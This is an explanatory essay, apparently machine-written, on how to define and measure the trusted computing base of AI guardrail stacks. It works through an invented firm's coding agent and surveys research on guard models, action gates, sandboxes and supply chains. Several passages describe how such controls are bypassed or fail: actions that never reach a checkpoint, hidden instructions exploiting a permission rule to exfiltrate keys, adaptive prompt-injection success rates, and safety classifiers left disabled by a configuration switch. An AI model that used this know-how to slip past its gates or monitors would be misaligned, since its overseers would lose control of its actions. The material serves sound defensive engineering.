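# Sizing the trusted computing base of an AI guardrail stack

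## What a guardrail stack is and what it means to trust a part of it

A guardrail stack is all the software and configuration that checks, blocks or limits what an AI system reads, writes or does. The system's main model answers requests and, if it works as an agent, also proposes actions such as running a command or fetching a web page. The stack around it often includes a second AI model that classifies requests as allowed or forbidden, an ordinary program that inspects each proposed command, and many settings files.

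The trusted computing base (TCB) of a stack consists of every part whose failure can break a stated security claim. The idea comes from US military computing of the 1970s and 1980s, when people with different security clearances had to share one machine. It applies to AI because a guard depends on much software that isn't sold as a guard. For example, a classifier that sorts requests perfectly in the laboratory can still miss a harmful request in the last paragraph of a text if the program that feeds it the text drops that paragraph.

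### An invented firm and its two claims

The firm that serves as the example from here on does not exist, and its figures are made up. It gives its programmers a coding agent, which receives 100,000 requests a month. The firm's policy forbids 1,000 of those (a request to copy customer records into a test file, say). Over the same month the agent proposes 200 commands that would, if they ran, write somewhere outside the folder of the project at hand. The firm makes two claims about its guardrail stack:

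- **Claim A:** the stack blocks forbidden requests.
- **Claim B:** no command writes outside the project folder.

These can fail separately. Many of the 200 commands may come from innocent requests. For example, a programmer asks for a fix to a failing test, and the agent proposes to update a shared library one folder over. Even a perfect filter on requests would not stop that command. When the harm of a forbidden request is entirely in the text of the reply, even perfectly confining the agent to the folder does not prevent it.

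Claim B closely resembles claims made about real products. OpenAI describes two layers of control for its coding agent Codex. The operating system limits what the agent can touch, typically to the current workspace, and an approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask.

### The path of one request

Suppose one of the firm's programmers asks the agent to rename a logging option throughout a project and then run the tests. The request first goes through text clean-up, a small program that standardizes characters, for instance by turning two encodings of the same accented letter into one. A tokenizer then cuts the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each piece with a number. The models that follow receive only these numbers.

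The numbers go to the guard model, a separate AI model that classifies text or actions as allowed or forbidden. It runs inside an inference engine, the program that loads a model's weights onto the chips, does the arithmetic and shares the hardware among many requests at once. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a guard model that checks whether a request falls within an agent's job before the agent receives it. Its designers considered four architectures and chose a general language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, partly because one model can serve many different agents with little customisation. This adds a second large model to the stack, along with everything needed to run it.

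If the guard model lets the request pass, the main model receives it, usually through its own tokenizer and inference engine. The main model then proposes an action, here a command that edits forty files. An action gate reads the command and allows it, refuses it or asks a person. The gate needs a parser, a program that works out the structure of a string of characters, such as which word names the command, which words are file names and where a second command begins. If the gate allows the command, the shell (the program that carries out typed commands) parses it again by its own rules and runs it.

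Many stacks run the command inside a sandbox, where the operating system limits which files the program can write and whether it can reach the network. The gate checks the command's text before it runs, and the sandbox then limits the running process regardless of that text. *AgentTrust* (2026), a proposal for checking agents' tool calls, treats the two as complementary because sandboxes only constrain where an action executes. It also gives a reason not to use a general-purpose guard model as the gate. Llama Guard, a well-known family of small classifiers, classifies a disk-wiping command by the text around it and does not consider that the command is irreversible.

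The main model then reads the command's output as new text, and the loop starts again. Since that text may come from a stranger's file, a carefully designed stack checks it too. *MAS-Guard* (2026) places its guard at five kinds of event: user input, tool registration, tool calls, tool results and agent replies.

Compilers translate the source code of these programs into machine instructions, and model compilers turn a neural network's arithmetic into routines for a particular chip. A release pipeline, an automated chain of build, test and install steps, then puts the programs, the models' weights and the settings onto the firm's servers. Anyone who controls the pipeline can replace every check described so far.

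Commercial coding agents have roughly this shape, with some variation at the gate. OpenAI's Codex lets users write rules that allow commands, forbid them or require approval based on their opening words, and either a person or an automatic reviewer can handle the approvals. In the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, a probe scans tool outputs and attaches a warning to suspicious ones, while a classifier running on Sonnet 4.6 judges each action before it executes. Because the action gate there is an AI model, any claim that depends on the gate also depends on that model, its tokenizer and its inference engine.

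Human review of each action is being phased out. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that from 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of its plans, including Pro and Team, would use the automated check instead of asking the user to approve each action. A person who reads every command is slow and gets bored, but sometimes catches the gate's mistakes. Without that person, claim B depends only on software and settings.

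### The trusted computing base

The standard definition of a trusted computing base (TCB) comes from the US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book. Its glossary defines the TCB as "the totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", including hardware and firmware, that together enforce a security policy. According to the same entry, correct enforcement also depends on administrators entering the right parameters, such as a user's clearance.

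In a guardrail stack, the parameters are stored in settings files. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* shows part of the configuration for the company's own coding agent, including a line that lets the agent write to a general development folder. That may well suit OpenAI, but if the invented firm copied the line and its programmers kept all their projects in that folder, claim B would be false even though the sandbox worked as designed.

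Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, describe the TCB more briefly as "a small amount of software and hardware that security depends on", as distinct from a much larger amount that can misbehave without affecting security. The Orange Book's glossary reads like a list of things built for protection, whereas this wording gives a test for any part, which is whether the security claim still holds if that part misbehaves. By this test a compiler belongs to the TCB, even though nobody built it for protection, because the claim can fail if the compiler misbehaves. The Orange Book's rationale chapter implies much the same test, since it requires that parts outside the base need no trust. A small base is desirable, but the definition doesn't require one, and the Department of Defense expressly allowed for cases in which the base is the entire system.

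An example in the 1992 paper shows how to keep the base small. To justify letting someone open a file, a system may have to search databases and query distant servers. All of that machinery can stay outside the base as long as a very simple algorithm checks the collected evidence at the end. Only that algorithm and the encryption it relies on, including the keys, have to work. A failure elsewhere may make the system wrongly refuse access, but must never make it wrongly grant access. Lampson and colleagues call such a system "fail-secure".

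For claim B, the main model can play the role of the distant server. If the gate and the sandbox behind it are sound, the claim holds however many clumsy or malicious commands the model writes, though the firm loses some working time. This is a reason to leave the main model out of the base, but *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, counts the core model's weights and system prompt as part of it.

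### Anderson's three conditions

The Orange Book took its idea of a reliable check from a study for the US Air Force, published as Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. The Air Force wanted one computer to serve users with different clearances, and Anderson's panel assumed that one of those users was malicious and could write programs. Their answer was a reference monitor. Whenever any program tries to reach data, another program or a device, the monitor compares the attempt with a list of what that user may do. The panel set three conditions for the mechanism that does this work:

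1. **Nobody can tamper with it.** If someone can alter the check, its verdicts are worth nothing.
2. **It always runs.** If some group of programs can skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves meet the other two conditions.
3. **It is small enough for complete analysis and testing.** Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

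Anderson applied the conditions to a commercial machine, the Honeywell 635 with its operating system GCOS III. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But a program that needed to read from or write to a device had to call the operating system's supervisor, and most of the supervisor ran with the register's check switched off, so the check did not always run. If the supervisor is counted as the monitor instead, it had 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many for complete analysis, and attack exercises against it had already succeeded. The panel added that every other commercial system was open to similar criticism.

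More than fifty years later, the second condition is still hard to meet. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026) listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can turn into an effect, from calls to a remote tool server to background processes that outlive the command that started them. They then ran 15 fixed actions under eight arrangements of controls, while a sensor in the kernel (the core of the operating system) recorded what happened. One arrangement combined the agent's own permission checks with a gateway, a checkpoint on the traffic to tool servers. It checked every tool call, but the other eight of the 15 actions, including file writes and newly started processes, took effect without any policy check.

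Moving the control into the kernel helped less than one might expect. According to Toyoda and colleagues, a control there can cover 13 of the 15 paths unconditionally. But ActPlane, the kernel product they tested, checked only seven of the 15 actions. It missed the other eight, including all seven tool calls, because a kernel control checks only the operations to which its makers have attached it. The researchers chose the 15 actions themselves, and the actions exercise only four of the 15 paths, so the results don't measure how often working agents slip past their controls. They still bear on claim B, because a gate's rules can't stop a file write that never reaches the gate. "Checked" here meant only that an action crossed a checkpoint, and the verdict could still have been wrong.

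A guard model can't meet the third condition, because nobody can completely examine a network of 30 billion parameters or test it on every possible request. The model still belongs to the base of claim A, so the firm has to rely on statistical evidence of how often it errs. The Department of Defense faced a similar problem with large operating systems to which security had been added late. It agreed to evaluate them, but only in the lower classes, reasoning that no test of something so complex can be exhaustive.

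An action gate with fixed rules has better prospects. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proposes a gate in which the main model proposes an action from a finite vocabulary, a deterministic checker containing no language model decides whether to allow it, and an adapter turns each approved action into a real tool call. The paper's theorem states that if the checker is correct and every action passes through it, no text from the main model, however persuasive, can bring about an action that the checker denies. This guarantee is useful, but most of the engineering lies in showing that the rules are right and that no path bypasses the checker. The adapter needs the same care, because if it turned an approved action into the wrong file operation, it could break claim B even though the checker worked perfectly.

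### Trusted and trustworthy

In computer security, "trusted" is closer to a warning than to the compliment it is in ordinary English. Gollmann (2006), in *Why Trust is Bad for Security*, recalls that in the 1980s trusted components were those that could hurt you, and trustworthy components were those that came with evidence that they would not. Trusted computing bases, he writes, "do not guarantee trust, they ask for it". The US standards institute NIST similarly reserves "trustworthy" for what deserves to be trusted to meet some critical requirement. Evidence-based confidence that a claim holds is called assurance.

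If the firm has no sandbox, the parser in its action gate is fully trusted, because a command can write outside the project folder if the parser misreads a file name. But the parser isn't trustworthy. A programmer copied it from an open-source project two years ago and nobody has tested it since, so there is no evidence of how often it misreads file names. If the firm then runs the parser and the shell side by side on a million commands and finds no disagreement, the parser becomes more trustworthy but is still just as trusted. To make it less trusted, the firm has to change the design, for example by adding a sandbox that stops the stray write even if the parser misreads the file name. Claim B then depends on the sandbox and whoever wrote its list of writable folders, rather than on the parser.

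## Stating the claim and drawing the boundary

The same software can have a small trusted base for one claim and a huge one for another, so sizing it starts with wording the claim. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* (2010), a guide to written arguments that software has some property, defines a claim as a statement that someone can evaluate for truth and support with objective evidence.

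The firm's claim A, "the stack blocks forbidden requests", is too vague for a log to refute. Suppose 80 of the month's 1,000 forbidden requests get past the guard model. A defender of the claim can reply that the stack does block forbidden requests, though not all of them, that the main model refused most of the 80 itself, or that the policy never really covered them. If no log could refute the claim, no component's failure could make it false, so nobody can say which components belong to its trusted base.

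### Two claims that can fail

The firm therefore rewrites both claims:

- **Claim A:** in any month, at least 95% of the requests that the current written policy forbids never reach the main model.
- **Claim B:** no process that starts from an agent's command, directly or through other processes, changes a file outside the open project folder, whether or not a person approved the command.

Claim A now has a rate, a text that defines what is forbidden, and a point by which forbidden requests must be stopped. If 1,000 forbidden requests arrive in a month and 51 get through, the claim is false. The stopping point also affects the boundary of the trusted computing base. If the firm had instead promised that no programmer receives a harmful answer, refusals by the main model would count as successes, and the base would include the main model's weights.

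Claim B needed less work, because a single stray write was already enough to refute the old wording. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* sets a similar target for its own design of zero executed tool calls that violate the policy on tests with planted instructions. One such call is enough to fail, though a clean benchmark score doesn't prove the general claim. The old wording of claim B didn't say whether a background process counts as part of the command that started it, or what happens when someone approves a stray write. The new wording settles both questions, but test tools often write to a temporary folder elsewhere on the disk, so the firm has to move that folder into the project or write an exception into the claim.

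Splitting a claim into sub-claims, an option the 2010 guide also recommends, helps to find components. Claim B holds if every process starts inside the sandbox, the operating system enforces the sandbox's limits, and the list of writable folders contains only the project. Giving the folder list its own sub-claim makes it hard to overlook.

### Who or what may misbehave

The firm also has to write down which parties could misbehave without making its claims false. It names the programmers who send requests, the strangers whose files the agent reads, and the main model. It leaves out its own administrators, which means it trusts them.

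The meaning of the 95% in claim A depends on this list. A programmer who rewords a refused request until it passes is searching for the other 5%. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about a check that correctly denies access 99% of the time, since attackers can exploit the remaining 1%. Unless the firm has measured its guard model against persistent attackers, it should explicitly limit claim A to ordinary traffic.

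For claim B, the firm can be much more pessimistic about the main model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes no assumption about whether the model is misaligned, contains a backdoor or has been misled by a malicious web page, because a block on a forbidden action works the same way in each case. It also treats the model as a possible attacker of the trusted base, so any interface the model can reach must withstand hostile use, just as an operating system must handle whatever calls a hostile program makes.

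*PerMIT* (2026), a scheme for protecting agents' stored memory, describes its models as "isolated from the attacker, not assumed benign". Isolation is still an assumption someone has to check. *Kairos* (2026), for instance, treats the agent's model as untrusted but assumes the company serving it doesn't collude with the attacker.

### The membership test

Under Lampson and colleagues' definition, a component is in the trusted computing base if its misbehavior could make the claim fail. Misbehavior includes anything the component's position allows, such as returning any verdict, printing any text, or writing any file its account can reach. Since "trusted" does not mean "trustworthy", a thoroughly tested operating system kernel is in the base of claim B, and an erratic main model can be outside it.

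Checking components one at a time gives the wrong answer when two of them back each other up. Suppose the gate and the sandbox each independently block every stray write. If either fails alone, the other still stops the writes, so neither would count as trusted, even though claim B depends on at least one of them working.

The remedy is to test the components relied on as a set, T. T is a sufficient base if the claim holds whenever every member of T works as specified, even if everything outside T misbehaves at once in the worst combination. A stack can have several sufficient bases. For claim B, one would contain the sandbox and its folder list, and another, at least in principle, would contain the gate, its parser and the shell. The firm picks the sandbox because the operating system can block a write without interpreting the command.

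With that choice made, the firm can go down its list:

| Component | Claim A | Claim B, enforced by the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Text clean-up and tokenizers | In: the guard model may judge a different text from the one the main model reads | Out |
| Guard model's weights | In: they produce the verdict | Out |
| Guard model's policy text | In: a missing line can let a whole category through | Out |
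| Guard model's inference engine and model compiler | In: wrong arithmetic can flip a verdict | Out, if they cannot alter the sandbox or its settings |
| Main model's weights | Out: the request must stop before it reaches them | Out: the sandbox limits whatever they propose |
| Action gate, parser and shell | Out: they act after the request has passed | Out, if they cannot start a command outside the sandbox |
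| Program that starts the sandbox | Out | In |
| List of writable folders | Out | In |
| Operating system and hardware | In | In |
| Person who approves commands | Out | Out, if approval cannot lift the sandbox |
| Source-code compilers and release pipeline | In, for everything they build or install on this path | In, for the same reason |
| Administrators | In | In |

Claim A depends on both the guard model's weights and its policy text. If someone replaces the weights with ones that always output "allowed", all 1,000 forbidden requests pass. If someone deletes the policy's sentence about customer records, requests to copy those records may pass even though the weights haven't changed.

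For claim B, the trusted computing base includes neither the main model nor the guard model. The operating system would block every stray write even if the guard model approved it.

The entries with an "if" need checking on the actual machines. A model's weights are only numbers, but an inference engine is a program with an account, open files and perhaps a network connection. If it runs under the account that owns the sandbox's settings, a fault in the engine could rewrite those settings, so the engine is in the trusted computing base for claim B. Running the engine under a separate account with fewer rights removes it from that base.

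Leaving a component off the trusted list does not stop the system from depending on it. *AGATE* (2026) describes a defense that tracks where an agent's instructions came from. It counts only part of the software around the model as trusted, but warns that excluding the rest "does not remove these dependencies", so it also lists the host's interception of tool calls, the authentic delivery of approvals, and the access controls on policy files.

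### Whether the main model is trusted

Published designs seem to disagree about whether the main model belongs to the trusted computing base. *SoK* defines the base as components "whose compromise undermines system security" and includes the core model's weights and system prompt, the sandboxes and validators around tools, the storage of secrets, and the pipeline that indexes a company's private documents. Yet the same passage calls the model an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs validation before anything runs.

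Both statements can be true because they apply to different claims. *SoK* includes the absence of disallowed content in the agent's replies among the properties to protect. An attacker who replaces the weights can violate that property without making a tool call. For a claim about what commands can change, later checks can make the weights irrelevant. But "system security" is about as vague as the firm's first version of claim A, so a reader can't tell which component matters to which claim.

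*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* proposes a design, Trinity, with no language model in its trusted computing base. The base consists of a parser for proposed actions, a policy engine, a component that labels data and checks where it flows, the adapters to tools, and an append-only audit log. The claim is correspondingly narrow and covers only forbidden actions and prohibited data flows through channels Trinity controls. It expressly excludes harm through permitted actions, such as a harmful email from someone allowed to send email.

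The membership test suggests two corrections to Trinity's list. The list includes the audit log, but a faulty log wouldn't let a forbidden action through, so the log belongs to a separate claim about accountability. The list also omits the host operating system, even though a faulty one could run an action that the policy engine had denied.

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, also exclude the agent and its model from the trusted computing base. They rely on a registry that certifies agents' identities, a local security kernel, a Linux facility that limits running processes, cryptography, and adapters to models, tools and storage. In their discussion of limitations, they add that the base includes two language-model classifiers, because their verdicts affect what the agent reads and what it may do. They call the resulting base large and say they have not minimized it.

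The classifiers matter for only some of the claims. A fooled classifier can let a malicious web page through to the agent, but it can't let a tool exceed its allowlist (the files and addresses the tool may access), because the operating system enforces the allowlist.

*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) places language models and classifiers outside its trusted computing base, but allows that some policy decisions, such as whether data is sensitive, may depend on a classifier. In those cases, it guarantees only that the system enforces the classifier's decision. If the claim is that no customer records leave the company, the classifier that decides what counts as a customer record is in the base, even if the architecture diagram puts it outside.

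The longest list of trusted components is in *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), which describes a runtime for agents that can acquire new tools as they work. Model output is untrusted there too. The trusted computing base includes the runtime's managers, the Python interpreter, the storage backend, the host operating system, the policies for outside services, any administrator who can edit the database directly, and the person who approves an action. If the optional graphical interface is on, the base also includes that interface's whole software stack and supply chain.

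Zhang counts more of what a working system needs, so the longer list for Agent libOS doesn't mean that it has a larger base than Trinity. Any working version of Trinity would also need an operating system, some storage and a way to run its code. Zhang also lists what Agent libOS does not claim, including a sandbox as strong as one in the operating system's kernel. A firm that wanted claim B would have to put such a sandbox underneath Agent libOS.

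*Trident* (2026) splits an agent across three language models, which plan, read untrusted text and write a policy for each task. It trusts none of them. Its short list of trusted components contains a reference monitor, the gateway through which a user approves calls, and a root policy that an administrator writes in advance. An appendix states five assumptions, C1 to C5. Together they require that every tool call passes through the monitor, tools accurately declare what they read and change, and the storage tracks which data depends on untrusted text. They also require that the solver that compares policies is sound, the user is trustworthy, and calls run one at a time and finish.

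The tools' declarations and the solver meet the membership test, so they belong to the base as much as the monitor does. The numbering is useful because an assessor can take C2, the assumption about declarations, to a particular tool and look for an effect that its maker didn't declare. A reader who stops at the short list wouldn't know to make this check. Assumptions should be checked even where there is a proof. *The HACMS program* (2017) reports that the bugs testers found in CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, were in parts that the proof had assumed to be correct.

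Trident also shows how a small change to the claim can put a model back in the trusted computing base. Its theorem is that every executed call passes the root policy, whatever the three models do. But Trident is meant to stop calls the user didn't intend, and the root policy is too broad for that. In one example, it would let the agent share an attendee list with everyone at the company. The policy-writing model sets the narrower limit for the task. An attacker can't steer that model, because it never reads untrusted text, but it could still write a bad policy on its own. It is therefore in the base if the claim is that the agent does only what the user intended.

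Part of the apparent dispute comes from comparing a description of existing systems with a recommended design, which don't contradict each other. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that in many existing systems the model is already a central part of the trusted computing base, because developers train it never to do something and then rely on that. They doubt that anyone can build provable defenses this way. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which analyzes the same eleven real attacks, recommends putting enforcement outside the model. In that design, the base consists of the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy, the reference monitor and any part of a tool that enforcement needs.

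Because claim B leaves the main model out of the trusted computing base, the firm can replace that model without revising the argument for the claim. However, claim B covers nothing the model writes in its replies. Including a model in the trusted computing base allows claims about meaning, but the evidence is then statistical, and the firm must run new tests for every new set of weights.

Whether such statistical claims are worth making remains disputed. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* argues that a system which usually follows policy is not secure. That argument is persuasive for stray writes, where a sandbox can do better, but less so for claim A, because whether a request is forbidden depends on its meaning, which no fixed rule can judge reliably. Without the guard model, all 1,000 forbidden requests would reach the main model.

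### Settings and approving people

A settings file, such as the one whose copied line would defeat claim B, is easy to leave out of the base as "only configuration". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes such a case in Claude Code, which required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses. Its rules mistakenly let one such command run without approval, so instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent send out secrets, such as access keys.

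*Trident* gives a smaller example. In 909 attacked runs with one of its models, one attack succeeded even assuming a careful human reviewer. The root policy for that group of tasks let the agent visit web pages without asking.

AgentKernel reduces the dependence on any one list by combining several:

S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx

Here S_dev is what the developer declared, S_ops is what the operator granted, and S_ctx is what the current context allows. The agent gets only the permissions that appear in all three. If the operator grants access to a folder by mistake, the agent still can't open it if either of the other lists omits it. This helps with such mistakes, but Zou and colleagues still assume somebody has specified the policies correctly. Even perfect enforcement can't establish that a policy matches what its owner meant, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls verifying this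 an open research problem.

The person who approves commands is also easy to forget. If clicking "approve" lets a command run outside the sandbox, that person is in the base of claim B. So is the screen that displays the command, because a misleading display could lead the person to approve something other than what is shown. Zhang lists the approver explicitly, *Trident* assumes a trustworthy user in C4, and *PerMIT* assumes that the attacker doesn't control the user's decisions. One of Trinity's example policies requires a step that the user confirms, but Trinity lists neither the user nor the confirmation screen.

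*Trident* also measured how much depends on this person. On a benchmark where the agent must read the text that contains the attack, 3.4% to 4.8% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model, when the experimenters approved every request. The strongest adaptive attack succeeded 10% of the time. When they assumed a reviewer who rejects every request that shows the attacker's call, none succeeded.

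Real reviewers fall somewhere in between. Only 5.7% to 8.8% of the approval requests in the attacked runs showed the attacker's call, so a reviewer would see roughly 10 to 17 other requests for each bad one, and many more in ordinary use. If the reviewer approved one in ten bad requests, *Trident* estimates that at most 0.6% of the recorded attacks would succeed.

The firm can take the approver out of claim B's base by making the sandbox impossible to lift. A programmer will then have to change the shared library in the next folder by hand whenever a fix requires it.

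## Measuring the size of the trusted base

The operating system and the list of writable folders each take one row in the firm's list for claim B, although the operating system may have tens of millions of lines of code and the folder list three lines of text. People measure the size of a trusted base by counting lines of code, software packages, the people and organisations that can change a part, or the settings that can switch the guard off. The same system can look large by one of these counts and small by another.

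### Lines of code

Counting lines makes sense if programmers make mistakes at a fairly steady rate, so that more code contains more bugs. *The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) quotes published estimates of between 0.5 and 6 bugs per thousand lines. For Linux, which had about 26 million lines at the time, that range gives 13,000 to 156,000 bugs. Few of those would let a command write outside the project folder, and a server loads only a fraction of the drivers in the count. Line counts therefore predict the number of dangerous bugs in a trusted base poorly, but they work better for comparing designs of very different sizes. *seL4* (Heiser, 2026) puts the kernel of an ordinary operating system at about a thousand times the size of a microkernel, which keeps only the most basic functions.

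Only lines inside the trusted base should count towards its size. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents wrote 87,245 lines of Rust for programs that check the answers of automated solvers, plus 44,653 lines for the proof assistant Isabelle. According to the paper, verifying the checkers with proof tools took the solvers' answers and the agents' code out of the base, though some parsers are still labelled as trusted. Counting all of the project's more than 130,000 lines would therefore overstate the base. A few unproved lines can also matter more than thousands of proved ones. One checker passed verification even though its output code could still print the wrong verdict.

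Line counts don't measure model weights. The firm's guard model might be a file of 30 billion numbers that a few thousand lines of code load and multiply. If someone swapped in weights that let everything through, the line count would stay the same, and no one could spot the problem by reading the file. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, distinguish scripts and settings from trained weights, whose behavior people can't work out by inspection.

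A parameter count can't replace a line count, because a longer program usually has more bugs, while a larger guard model often makes fewer mistakes. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy. The useful figure for weights is therefore a measured error rate, which can't be added to a line count. AgentKernel's trusted base mixes network services, kernel modules and language models, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge, so no single unit could express its size.

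### Packages

A package is a bundle of code published under a name and a version number. A program declares its direct dependencies, and these bring in transitive dependencies, the packages they need themselves. Packages are easy to count because the installer already keeps a list, and the count shows how many packages arrived without anyone at the firm choosing them. But a ten-line helper and an entire deep-learning framework each count as one package.

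Package counts are also hard to compare across programming languages. Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, resolved the dependencies of 50 popular projects in each of ten package ecosystems. Java projects on Maven averaged 24.7 transitive packages for each declared one, against 4.3 for JavaScript's npm and 1.5 for Python. Yet the average Java project needed almost as many packages in total as the average JavaScript project, 80.3 against 83.7, because JavaScript programmers declare more of them, 30.9 on average against 5.4. The npm figures also include tools used only during development, while for Maven Arafat mentions only dependencies for compiling and running. If the firm rewrote its action gate in another language, it would learn little from a change in the package count.

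*Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) applied several measures to the same 39 Python libraries. Together, the libraries brought in 88 packages with 1.46 million lines of code, which 128 publishing accounts could change. The line count covers only Python files, so it leaves out the compiled C code that does the intensive computation in some of these libraries. A scan of the same packages found no known vulnerabilities, so a clean scan doesn't show that the trusted base is small.

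The paper replaces the libraries with single files that use only Python's standard library, and scores these replacements at zero on every measure. The replacements remove 128 accounts from the base, but a program that uses them still depends on the standard library and on the new files, which a language model drafted. The score counts neither. The paper calls its measures proxies for the attack surface.

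### A stack of 392 million lines

Cesarano and Monperrus counted lines and packages for a whole AI system. They listed the roles such a system must fill, from storing training data to serving a finished model, and had a language model propose open-source projects for each. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as an AI lab's engineering blog, documented its use in production. This left 48 projects, with at least one in every role, and they used a specific released version of each.

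For most languages, the ecosystem's own package manager resolved the dependencies. The tool scc counted lines of code, excluding comments, blank lines, and generated or copied-in files. The 48 projects contain 82.6 million lines and declare 4,664 packages. Resolving those declarations gives 11,508 transitive packages with another 309 million lines, or nearly four for every line an operator chooses directly. The total is about 392 million lines. Shared infrastructure, such as software for running containers and collecting logs, accounts for 51 million of the 82.6 million direct lines.

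A guard relies on only part of the stack. The firm's action gate uses none of the message queues that collect data, the tools for cleaning and labelling it, the training frameworks or the search indexes. The firm's guard model needs an inference engine, a tokenizer and probably container software, but it can classify requests without data-labelling tools.

The training software produced the guard model's weights, so a fault or planted backdoor in it could reach the firm inside the weights file. By the membership test, it belongs to the base of claim A, even though it ran at another company months ago. It is outside the base of claim B, which doesn't depend on any model.

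The total is not an upper limit either. Cesarano and Monperrus did not resolve transitive dependencies for C and C++ code, and their dependency graph leaves out anything a package manager doesn't track, such as the Linux kernel and chip drivers, both of which guard models need. The firm would do better to apply the same method to the components that passed its own membership test, then add the kernel and drivers by hand.

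### People and organisations

Each package that a guardrail stack depends on has maintainers who can publish new versions of it. *Small World with High Risks* (2019), a study of npm, counts a package's implicitly trusted maintainers, meaning the people whose code it relies on directly or through other packages. The average npm package had 40 and the average popular one had 20, but more than 600 highly popular packages had at least 100.

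For Python, *I Know What You Imported Last Summer* (2021) puts the average at 49 for the top 10,000 packages in 2019 and treats any number above 20 as a critical concern. That threshold doesn't help a firm decide which packages to examine first, because the average popular package far exceeded it.

The number of packages doesn't reliably show how many people can change them. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* reports that the data-checking library pydantic brings in only five packages, but 14 accounts can change them. Having fewer people isn't always safer, either. According to Open Source Security (2025), about half of the 13,000 most downloaded npm packages have a single maintainer. An attacker then has only one account to steal, but there may be nobody else to notice a bad release.

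Counting maintainers misses machines that publish packages automatically, which is how attackers released a backdoored version of LiteLLM, a library for calling AI models. It also misses companies that serve models over a network. If the firm rents its guard model, the provider can replace the weights without any package changing. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's score for recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, and customers could not go back to the earlier version.

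The firm can reduce its exposure by pinning, which means naming the exact version of each package to install. A maintainer who later turns malicious can't change a version the firm has already pinned, though the firm then has to update its pinned versions itself to get security fixes. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,660 public repositories that contain configuration for coding agents. Among the 1,063 that declared external tool servers, 24.5% left at least one server's package unpinned.

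### Settings that switch the guard off

For each claim, the firm can list every setting that would disable a check, such as a flag that starts commands without the sandbox. The list is usually short, and it reveals failures that line counts miss.

From May 2025 to April 2026, classifiers meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* put the scale at roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026) attributes the failure to one configuration switch intended for internal testing, which could have caused it even if the classifier's code had no errors. The switch turned off both the blocking and the log entries that would have shown reviewers what the classifier had flagged.

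A count of settings doesn't show how many people use them. Anthropic reported that in June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Among active command-line users, 5% had a rule that allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python that in practice allow almost as much. Auto mode suspends these broad rules. If the invented firm had a gate but no sandbox, and a quarter of its sessions bypassed the gate, about 50 of the month's 200 stray commands would run unchecked, however good the gate's parser was.

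Kapner and colleagues found far fewer broad permissions. Of the repositories they studied, 2.5% granted wide rights to execute commands, and 3.8% approved tools broadly in advance through skills, which are reusable sets of instructions for an agent. One likely reason for the gap is that people keep their most permissive rules in personal settings and don't publish them. The study measured the permissions declared in the files and didn't test what the agents could then do.

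An assessor who counts dangerous settings needs to know how the particular version of the agent applies them. Kapner and colleagues' scanner and a separate script that checked it both treated one kind of rule as permission to run any command. According to the Claude Code documentation, the rule does not grant that permission, and correcting the mistake removed 62 findings. The script had missed the mistake because the same team wrote both programs with the same misunderstanding.

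### Whether a smaller kernel would have helped

Measuring the trusted base is worthwhile only if a smaller base fails less often or less badly. Biggs, Lee and Heiser tested this for operating systems by taking all 115 Linux flaws rated "critical" as of late 2017 and examining how each would have affected a system built around a microkernel. In Linux, device drivers, file systems and network code all run inside the kernel with full control of the machine, so a bug in any of them can compromise the whole system. With a microkernel, they run as separate programs that hold only the rights they need.

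The researchers imagined a bug-free application that needs the network, stored files and the screen. Two of them independently judged how each flaw would affect it, and the third settled disagreements. Three flaws came with too little information, which left 112:

| Effect on the application with a microkernel | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 29% |
| None, if the kernel also has a proof of correctness | 12 | 11% |
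| One service could become unavailable | 19 | 17% |
| An attacker could still read or alter data in one service | 43 | 38% |
| Same as on Linux | 5 | 4% |

A system built on a proved microkernel such as seL4, which has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, would have eliminated 40% of the flaws. In all, 96% would no longer have been critical. One of the five exceptions was in a touchscreen driver that could rewrite the phone's start-up software, which runs before any kernel.

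The benefit for claim B would be smaller than 96%. The study's flaw-by-flaw ratings show that an attacker could still alter data in 35 of the 43 partly contained cases. If the affected service were the file system, the attacker could write outside the project folder. Adding the five unchanged flaws gives 40 of 112, so as many as 36% of the flaws might still have threatened the claim.

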